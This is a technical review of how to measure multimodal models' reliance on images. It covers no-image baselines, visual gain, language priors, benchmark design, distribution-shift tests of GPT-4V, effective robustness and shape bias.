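A model that ignores the image gives the same answers whether the picture is clear, blurred or missing. Its accuracy never drops, so by the usual measure it is perfectly robust. Few models ignore images altogether, but many can answer a large share of a benchmark's questions from the text alone.

Researchers estimate this share by asking the same questions with the image withheld. The resulting accuracy is the no-image baseline, $\mathrm{Acc}_\varnothing$. Saxena and colleagues call the difference between clean accuracy and this baseline the visual gain:

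$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_\varnothing$$

Suppose one model scores 60% with clean images and 50% without images, while another scores 80% and 30%. If fog removes half the points each model gains from seeing the image, both score 55%. They have lost the same share of that gain, but the first model's score has fallen by 5 points and the second's by 25, so the first looks five times as robust when only the drop in score is compared.

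An image classifier's accuracy depends almost entirely on the image. Without it, a classifier guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time.

### Language priors and VQA-CP

People who write questions about a photograph leave clues to the answer in the wording. In the first VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". Researchers call such regularities language priors. The question writers could also see the photograph, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. A program that answered "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time.

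Goyal and colleagues compared a simple VQA system with a version that received only the question. The full system scored 54.4% and the question-only version 48.2%, so the image added just 6.2 points.

To make answers depend more on the image, Goyal and colleagues paired photographs in VQA v2. Workers looked at 24 photographs resembling the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. They found none for 22% of the questions, often because the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. After both systems were retrained on the balanced data, the question-only version still scored 43.0%, against 51.6% with the image, so the gain from the image had grown but was still only 8.6 points.

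In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) left the answer priors in the training data but made them misleading in the test. Their dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), groups VQA questions that share both their opening words and their answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white". Each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both sets use the same kind of photographs, so the distribution shift is in the answers, not the images.

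The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on the matching version of VQA-CP. Its score on yes/no questions fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, which is worse than random guessing. This suggests that the system was still following the answer frequencies of its training data, which no longer matched those of the test data.

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a VQA system had overcome language priors, and scores on it rose steadily. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that much of the improvement came from how Agrawal and colleagues had built the dataset. For a given question opening, answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a method can score well by favouring answers that were rare in training.

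Teney and colleagues wrote a program that answers using only the first few words of the question, without using the image. It picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to the answer's frequency in training. The program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, while the best published methods in their comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. On questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, the program's yes/no score was only 55.4%.

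Two habits had kept this hidden. Most researchers tuned their methods on the test set because VQA-CP has no separate validation set, and this favors the inversion trick, even unintentionally. They also checked ordinary accuracy only after retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and the trick does little harm. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on held-out training questions and looking mainly at questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, on which their random program scored 0.02%.

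### Why training permits a model to ignore the image

The priors of one dataset matter less for large multimodal models, which learn from far more varied data, but training can still leave them with little reason to use the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this in terms of the training loss $-\log p(a \mid x, q)$. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The average losses of the two differ by

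$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, X) = I(A; X \mid Q)$$

Here $A$, $Q$ and $X$ are the answer, question and image, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference, $I$, is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

In the first VQA dataset, the answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. That leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Even a model that read every image perfectly could gain at most 0.14 bits per question over one that used only the text. This comparison is between ideal models, so it doesn't prove that real models ignore images, but it shows how little a model can gain from using them. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched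 images, so a model never learns how to handle them.

### What models score without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured the effect in four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used six benchmarks, three on general subjects (two with videos) and three on medicine and microscopy. They tested the models normally, then removed the images and left the prompts unchanged, so a prompt could still include the instruction to answer "based on the microscopy image". They also lowered GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from high to medium for the runs without images, which made no significant difference on the datasets where they checked.

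Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks. They also tended to describe images that weren't there, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage effect. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images, the models they tested described nonexistent images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number when there was no image to read it from.

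The 70–80% figure is less dramatic than it seems because both accuracies in the ratio include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, keeping 67% of its accuracy.

Tests of newer models show that the share of accuracy they keep without the image depends on the answer format. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from a benchmark about Polish language and culture. GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 78.7% to 52.2%, close to chance, so it kept 66% of its original accuracy. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 7.6%, so it kept 13%. The annotators had rewritten or removed questions that models could answer from text alone,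 so models would probably keep more of their accuracy without images on other benchmarks.

A fairer ratio subtracts the chance level $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_\varnothing - c}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the chance score for three of their benchmarks. Their version of MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so chance is 25%. The other two have five options, so chance is 20%.

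| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

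Without images, GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its above-chance accuracy, so the main finding still holds after correcting for chance. Gemini-3-Pro depends on the images much more. On MicroVQA, they added 36.7 points to its 32.1% accuracy without images, and on MedXpertQA-MM they added 39.9 points to 37.9%. These figures conflict with the statement by Asadi and colleagues that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them.

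Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays. They took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, released about nine months before the X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the questions and answer options contain enough clues for a high score without the images, much as the words "Do you see a" were a clue to the answer in the first VQA dataset. It does not show that the model is a better radiologist, because the model was trained on questions in the same style.

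A no-image baseline also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model answers more conservatively when told to guess, though they did not examine the model's internals. A tester who uses such a prompt may therefore underestimate the baseline and overestimate how much the image helps. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because its training data included parts of these public benchmarks.

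Refusals can push the no-image baseline below chance. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% without images on the SEED benchmark, where random guessing scores 24.3%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, which makes refusals less common, raised its score to 26.8%.

A user would want a model that has received no image to decline to answer, and Ahmed and colleagues trained models to do this. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and taught the model to decline in the last three cases. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45–88% of the blank and wrong-image cases, and afterwards in 3–18%. But the trained models also declined some questions with valid images, 3.5–25% of them across four training runs of one model. A model trained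 this way has a no-image baseline near zero, so its visual gain is almost as large as its clean accuracy, even if it is no better at using images than before.

### Measuring a drop against the visual gain

To compare models and benchmarks with different visual gains, Saxena and colleagues divide the accuracy drop by the gain. If $\Delta$ is the drop under a particular change to the images, the relative corruption error is

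$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%$$

At 0% the change does no harm, and at 100% the model does no better than it would without the image.

This measure copes better with lucky guesses than a ratio of accuracies does. Suppose the image lets a model answer a share $k$ of the questions, and it guesses the rest with success rate $c$. Its clean accuracy is $k + (1-k)c$ and its no-image baseline is $c$, so its visual gain is $k(1-c)$. If blur reduces $k$ to $k'$, accuracy drops by $(k-k')(1-c)$, and

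$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{(k-k')(1-c)}{k(1-c)} \times 100\% = \frac{k-k'}{k} \times 100\%$$

The guessing rate cancels out, provided the model guesses as well with a blurred image as with none.

The results for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, show how much difference the division makes. The worst drop in each column is the largest drop across 133 ways of altering the images.

| Gemma-3-12B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
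|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.3% | 33.0% |
| No-image baseline | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| Visual gain | 44.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Worst drop | 32.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Accuracy after the worst drop | 53.2% | 23.1% |
| Relative corruption error | 73% | 92% |

Relative to the gain it gets from images, Gemma-3-12B is more fragile on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, although its score drops by more than three times as many points on MMBench. With damaged images, it keeps about a quarter of that gain on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, it scores less than one point above its no-image baseline, so the damaged images are almost useless to it.

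The 92% is uncertain, however, because its denominator, the visual gain, is small. Treating the answers to the 532 MMMU-Pro questions with and without images as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 16.1 points for the visual gain. Dividing 9.9 by those limits gives a range of 61% to 180%. The same calculation for MMBench gives about 67% to 80%. Based on the worst drops alone, the reversal could be due to sampling error.

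Averages over all 133 alterations are stronger evidence. Gemma-3-12B's mean relative corruption error is 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro, although its score drops by nearly the same amount on both, on average about 2.8 and 2.6 points. Even if the true gain on MMMU-Pro were 16.1 points, the mean error there would still be about 16%.

Relative corruption error is negative when a model scores higher on altered images than on clean ones. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro. Its visual gain there was only 7.1 points, so the average improvement was about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model hardly uses the images on this benchmark, but the small visual gain already shows that, and the negative value adds little. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so if the model happened to miss a few borderline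 questions on the clean images, nearly all of the drops would shift in the same direction.

Values above 100% need the same caution. Two alterations that Saxena and colleagues describe as "truly adversarial" lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 7.4 points, but this exceeds its gain of 7.1 points by only about two questions.

Visual gain can also vary widely within a single test. Ahmed and colleagues measured it in each of ten domains, including pathology slides, documents and video frames, and found gains from 1.2 to 77.3 points. When a test mixes domains like these, the average drop depends heavily on how many questions come from each.

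### Benchmarks that try to make the image necessary

Researchers can also try to remove questions that models can answer from language priors alone, rather than correct for those priors afterwards. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* built the MMStar benchmark this way, giving questions from existing benchmarks to eight language models without the images and discarding every question that more than two of them answered correctly. Some of the questions needed no knowledge, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Human reviewers then chose 1,500 of the remaining questions.

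The paper also compared GPT-4V's scores with and without images on the older benchmarks. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, GPT-4V scored 53.6% with images and 45.1% without, a gain of 8.5 points. On MMBench it scored 69.6% with images and 17.6% without, a gain of 52 points. MMBench's low no-image score is partly due to the scoring method. Random choice gets 0.0% in this comparison, presumably because it used circular evaluation, whereas Gemma-3-12B's 41.2% came from a single pass.

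Filtering of this kind removes questions that particular language models could answer in 2024, but it leaves other patterns in place. In *NaturalBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that in MMStar, "yes" is the right answer to yes/no questions three times as often as "no", and "sad" is the right answer to questions about emotions three times as often as "happy". A model can learn such frequencies by training on similar questions. To show this, Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, without images, on half of the questions in each of six popular benchmarks. On the other half, it scored well above chance, and sometimes as high as a version of LLaVA-1.5 they had trained with the images.

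Li and colleagues designed their own benchmark, NaturalBench, so that knowing which answers are common doesn't help a model. Each test item has two similar photographs and two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the photographs. They looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2 had mixed up. ChatGPT then wrote questions that would have different answers for the two photographs, and human annotators checked the answers.

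NaturalBench's strictest score, group accuracy, counts a group as correct only if the model answers all four combinations of two images and two questions correctly. A model that ignores the images and gives each question the same answer every time can get at most two of the four right, so its group accuracy is zero. Random guessing on yes/no questions gets $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%. GPT-3.5 stayed at chance even after training on half of the items. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used the same principle earlier, scoring pairs of similar scenes together so that question-only models scored zero.

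This design deals with language priors better than filtering does, but it is harder to use in robustness tests. GPT-4o scored more than 50 points below people, who scored above 90%, so accuracy has little room to fall for many models. Requiring four correct answers also magnifies drops in accuracy, as circular evaluation does. The photographs were selected because CLIP confused them, so models with CLIP-like vision encoders may start at a disadvantage, much as ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A.

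Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method that works on any existing benchmark. To compare a set of models, they first test each one without images, remove every question that at least one model gets right, and then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

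Many of the discarded questions were probably sound. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, all three would be wrong only $(3/4)^3$, or 42%, of the time, so the filter would discard 58% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. Adding more models would remove still more. Scores on the cleaned set also lose their usual meaning, because a model that gave the same answers with and without images would get 0%. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the second figure is best read as the share of the remaining questions that the model answered correctly only with the image.

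Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the model rankings on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapping places on both. After cleaning, they were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, where each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so neither swap is good evidence that the original ranking was wrong.

None of these methods tests whether a model needs the question. Kołos and colleagues tested this by giving models the image and the answer options but no question. GPT-5.4 chose the right option 47.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% when it had the question. Random guessing would score only 0.4% under the circular scoring. Evidently, the model could often answer correctly by picking the option that best fit the image. This is close to what CLIP does as a zero-shot classifier, so a robustness test built on such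 questions may measure little more than classification.

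## How did GPT-4V and its successors handle the distribution shifts used to test classifiers?

Soon after GPT-4V came out, *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it on 13 datasets built to test classifiers under distribution shift. Each dataset mixes images from several sources, or domains. For example, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples from five hospitals.

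Researchers normally train a classifier on some of the domains and test it on another. Han and colleagues did no training and measured GPT-4V's accuracy on images from all the domains together. They therefore had no in-distribution score and could not measure how much accuracy dropped under distribution shift.

Han and colleagues drew images at random from every class and domain, about 180 per dataset at first and about 1,800 after OpenAI raised its limit on daily requests. The prompt asked "What is in this image?", listed the class names, and requested an answer, a confidence score and a reason. A fixed list avoids most of the difficulty of grading free-text labels. But they left out ImageNet and its variants, such as ImageNet-R, because they considered a list of 1,000 names too long for a prompt.

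### Where GPT-4V led and where it guessed

The table gives accuracy on the larger samples. The CLIP model is smaller than the one in LLaVA-1.5, and "Gemini" means Google's Gemini Pro Vision.

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (objects in four styles) | 7 | 96% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 5 | 81% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
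| Office-Home (everyday items) | 65 | 78% | 70% | 89% | 92% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 345 | 58% | 37% | 68% | 75% |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 62 | 16% | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 10 | 21% | 49% | 46% | 52% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 323 | 6% | 1% | 26% | 34% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 2 | 50% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 23% | 16% | 34% | 34% |
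| NIH-Chest (chest X-rays) | 15 | 8% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| COVID (types of pneumonia) | 3 | 49% | 42% | 31% | 52% |
| DrugOOD Assay (molecules) | 2 | 52% | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| DrugOOD Scaffold (molecules) | 2 | 48% | 48% | 51% | 51% |

GPT-4V's clearest advantage over CLIP and LLaVA is on datasets with many classes, such as Office-Home, DomainNet and iWildCam. On PACS, all four models do so well that the test barely distinguishes them. On tumour tissue, pneumonia and molecules, GPT-4V does about as well as random guessing. The molecule task was to label a drawn structure "active" or "inactive", and in one case GPT-4V replied that a chemical structure has no active state in the sense of physical motion.

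Han and colleagues report that GPT-4V scored 88.8% on VLCS, but their own counts, 1,455 correct out of 1,799, give 80.9%. Correcting the error lowers GPT-4V's average over five of the datasets from 77.7% to 76.1%. Both averages exceed the 68.9% of the best specialised method in their comparison, but that method was trained on a limited set of known images, while GPT-4V was trained on a collection that OpenAI has not disclosed.

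The totals also exclude failed queries. On Office-Home, GPT-4V classified 1,599 of 1,800 images correctly and Gemini classified 1,528, but Gemini's percentage is higher because 142 of its queries failed and were not counted. On NIH-Chest, GPT-4V returned only 535 usable answers. Some queries failed because of usage limits or network faults, which are unrelated to the model's accuracy. Others may have failed because the model could not handle the image, and those should count as errors.

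Han and colleagues separately collected up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified. GPT-4V classified 77% of these correctly on Office-Home and 52% on DomainNet. It also classified every image correctly on three of the datasets where it had seemed to be guessing, including all 157 on Camelyon17. Most likely, CLIP nearly always gave one of the two possible answers and GPT-4V nearly always gave the other. If CLIP labels every sample normal, all its errors are tumours, and a model that labels every sample a tumour will get them all right even if it can't recognise tumours.

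### Altered images and examples in the prompt

Han and colleagues altered three of the datasets to test GPT-4V on images that could not have been in its training data. Random noise had little effect. On Office-Home, GPT-4V's score fell from 88.9% to 87.4%, and CLIP's fell from 77.8% to 74.1%.

They also used ControlNet, a tool for steering an image generator, to make new pictures in different styles. On the generated version of Office-Home, GPT-4V's accuracy was 75.5% and CLIP's was 72.2%, a lead of 3 points for GPT-4V, down from 11 on the original. This might mean GPT-4V had benefited from familiarity with the original images. But some generated pictures may not have shown the intended object, which would cap every model's accuracy and lower the most accurate models' scores the most. The generated versions of PACS and VLCS were, if anything, easier than the originals.

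Han and colleagues added two labelled examples to the prompt for four datasets on which GPT-4V had done badly. For Camelyon17, the examples were a normal sample and a tumour from one hospital, and the test image came from another. They report improvements of 3.7% on Camelyon17, 8.4% on COVID, 2.4% on DrugOOD Assay and 16.7% on NIH-Chest. They had reduced each task to two classes, so the improved scores are not comparable with those in the table. Telling GPT-4V to act as a chemistry expert raised its accuracy on molecules from 51.4% to 52.5%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a sample of 1,258.

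Newer tests differ too much from this one for their results to be added to the table. The 1,000-name prompt, at least, is no longer an obstacle. Kisel and colleagues used one with GPT-4o, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used one with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 6,874 images that test shape recognition. Researchers could now test commercial models on ImageNet-R and related datasets, though they would still need to interpret a high score.

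### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. The researchers evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 78 ordinary classifiers with no special robustness training. All the ordinary classifiers did worse on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, but their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

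Effective robustness is how far a model beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{std}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy. The relationship is a straight line only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

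In an invented example where the fitted line has $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$, an ordinary classifier's odds of being right are a third as high on shifted images as on standard ones. A classifier with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, so its predicted shifted accuracy is 50%.

| | Standard accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Drop | Effective robustness |
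|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 50% | 60% | 15 points | +10 points |
| Model B | 95% | 86% | 84% | 11 points | −2 points |

Model B is more accurate than Model A on the shifted images and loses less accuracy under the shift, but it does slightly worse on them than an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy would. Model A does much better than such a classifier would at its own standard accuracy. B is still the better choice for use today, but A is the better one to study when looking for a training method that improves robustness.

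Positive effective robustness isn't always useful. On sets of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their standard test accuracy. But among ResNet-50 models, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points, because it lowered accuracy overall. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even that was unreliable. One model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million Google images lost 0.2.

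*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other shifts, including FMoW's satellite images. But it found no usable line for Camelyon17, where models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher standard accuracy do worse under shift. Measuring effective robustness therefore requires first checking that ordinary classifiers follow a line.

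### Why the measure needs known training data

The standard test set is supposed to resemble the training data. ImageNet's test photographs resemble the training data of a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not that of CLIP or GPT-4V. A model trained on other images may score low on ImageNet for reasons unrelated to its general ability. The line then predicts a low accuracy on the shifted test set, which the model easily exceeds.

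Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, demonstrated the problem by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Changing only the standard test changed which group appeared more robust on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models did when the standard test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models did when it was held-out YFCC images.

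The choice of labels can also make a model look more robust than it is. On 625 photographs, Kisel and colleagues scored GPT-4o at 74.7% with ImageNet's original labels and 81.3% with corrected ones. The invented line above predicts shifted accuracies of 50% and 59% from those scores. Using the original labels for the standard test would therefore add 9 points to GPT-4o's effective robustness, even with the same answers on the shifted images.

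Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training set:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two accuracies. This greatly improves the predictions. For models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a large public collection of web images with captions) or on both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. The two accuracies together explained 98%. The LAION models' average advantage over four shifted sets shrank from 6.0 points to zero. Radford and colleagues' finding that CLIP closes up to 75% of the robustness gap relied on ImageNet alone as the standard test, so it may partly reflect the same mismatch.

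The remedy does not work for GPT-4V because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it requires full knowledge of the training data. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead derives a theoretical upper limit on how much a multimodal model's performance can change between two datasets, and compares it with measured changes for four models under 61 shifts. The measured changes clearly tracked the limit when the researchers controlled the severity of the shift. However, this method does not show whether a model had already seen similar images.

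### Generalisation or exposure?

GPT-4V may do well on cartoons and sketches because it learned about objects in a way that applies to any style, or because its training data contained many cartoons and sketches, perhaps including the test images themselves. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would lead to a high score. Han and colleagues nonetheless repeatedly took high accuracy as a hint that a model had seen such images in training, and low accuracy as a sign that it hadn't. They even suggested that the generated versions of PACS and VLCS might have been in the models' training data, although they had just made those images to be new.

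Researchers can test whether a model's robustness comes from having seen similar images by removing those images and retraining it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with CLIP. In a LAION collection of about 400 million images, they found near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. From a smaller version of the collection, they removed 8.3 million images that resembled the test drawings more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. Retraining on the remaining images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would score about 14% on the drawings.

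That seems to favour generalisation, but the reduced training set still contained millions of other drawings and paintings. For a test sketch of a dog, the researchers had removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and assembled 57 million images, almost all of them photographs. They then compared CLIP trained on this set with CLIP trained on a set of the same size in which renditions replaced 16 million of the photographs.

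| CLIP's training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |

Including renditions in the training data nearly doubled accuracy on renditions without affecting accuracy on photographs. Much of CLIP's success on ImageNet-R and similar tests therefore comes from training on images in those styles, though not mainly from copies of the test images. Training only on a wide variety of ordinary photographs was enough to keep CLIP's usual effective robustness on shifted photographs, such as those taken from unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet.

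These experiments used a small version of CLIP, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat them on GPT-4V. Outsiders can make new test images, but the style must also be rare on the web, because new images in a common style, such as cartoons, resemble ones the model probably saw in training. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark designed to be out of distribution even for models trained on web-scale data. High accuracy on such images would be better evidence of broad generalisation than any score on PACS.

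### Do multimodal models still prefer texture to shape?

Researchers can also ask which features of an image a model relies on. In a well-known study of classifiers, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used style transfer to make images in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, leaving out answers that match neither:

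$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of 96%, while an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 22%. If classifiers rely on texture, that would help explain why they fail on cartoons and sketches, which keep an object's outline but lose much of its surface detail.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested multimodal models on the same images, using multiple-choice questions with 16 options. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, far above ResNet-50's but well below people's. Most of the increase over ResNet-50 is already present in the encoder, since the CLIP model inside many of these systems has a shape bias of about 60% as a zero-shot classifier.

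The language model changes shape bias, but in no consistent direction. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 multimodal models with their own vision encoders and found four statistically significant differences. Shape bias rose by 4.2 points in the larger LLaVA-1.5 and by 7.4 in a version of InstructBLIP, and fell by 3.9 in the largest LLaVA-NeXT and by 9.5 in Emu2-Chat. The language model also made the decisions more extreme, with nearly all the probability going to a single option in the three models they examined. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable option was usually an unrelated class rather than the competing shape or texture.

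GPT-4V stood out for its low accuracy and stronger texture bias. It refused to answer 131 of 1,280 questions, while the other models refused fewer than 1%. Refusals reduce accuracy, but the shape-bias formula excludes them, so they do not explain the texture bias.

Prompts could shift the preference for shape without much effect on accuracy. InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the instructions. A language model had searched for the most effective prompts using the test images themselves, so a new prompt may not shift the bias as much. Instructions also only partly change people's preference. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

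Newer models respond to instructions about some features much more than others. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families, among others, on seven conflicts between features, which did not include texture against shape. When a picture of one object had another object's name written across it, Gemma-4-12B followed the text 6.6% of the time by default and 98.7% of the time when told to. Labelled examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-4V on medical images, almost never shifted these preferences reliably.

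Prompting worked poorly on images that combined the broad pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the object in the broad pattern 79.5% of the time. Gemma-4-12B chose it 44.1% of the time, which rose only to 56.5% with explicit instructions. Several of the features for which prompting worked poorly were hard to recover from the vision encoder's output vectors, so the language model may have received little information about them. By adding trained vectors inside the encoder, the researchers could steer this preference and the one between foreground and background to 87–99%. Blur removes fine detail and leaves the broad pattern, so it may reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on fine detail more than it would a person's.

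## Do blur, noise and distortion affect answers as they affect class labels?

ImageNet-C's method works on question answering with a small change. The tester corrupts each photograph at several severities, leaves the question and reference answer alone, and compares the model's accuracy on the corrupted and clean photographs. Studies find that multimodal models, like classifiers, lose little accuracy under some corruptions and much more under others. The worst corruptions differ from study to study, partly because the studies use different settings. Some alterations to the photograph also change the right answer, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model made more mistakes.

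### Early adaptations

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) applied 14 corruptions at five severities to 3,000 photographs from VQA v2, with about 16,000 questions. It tested three conventional VQA systems (ViLT, BLIP and VLE), two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and PNP, a system assembled from separate captioning and question-answering modules. On average, PNP lost 31% of its clean accuracy and the other five lost 8–10%.

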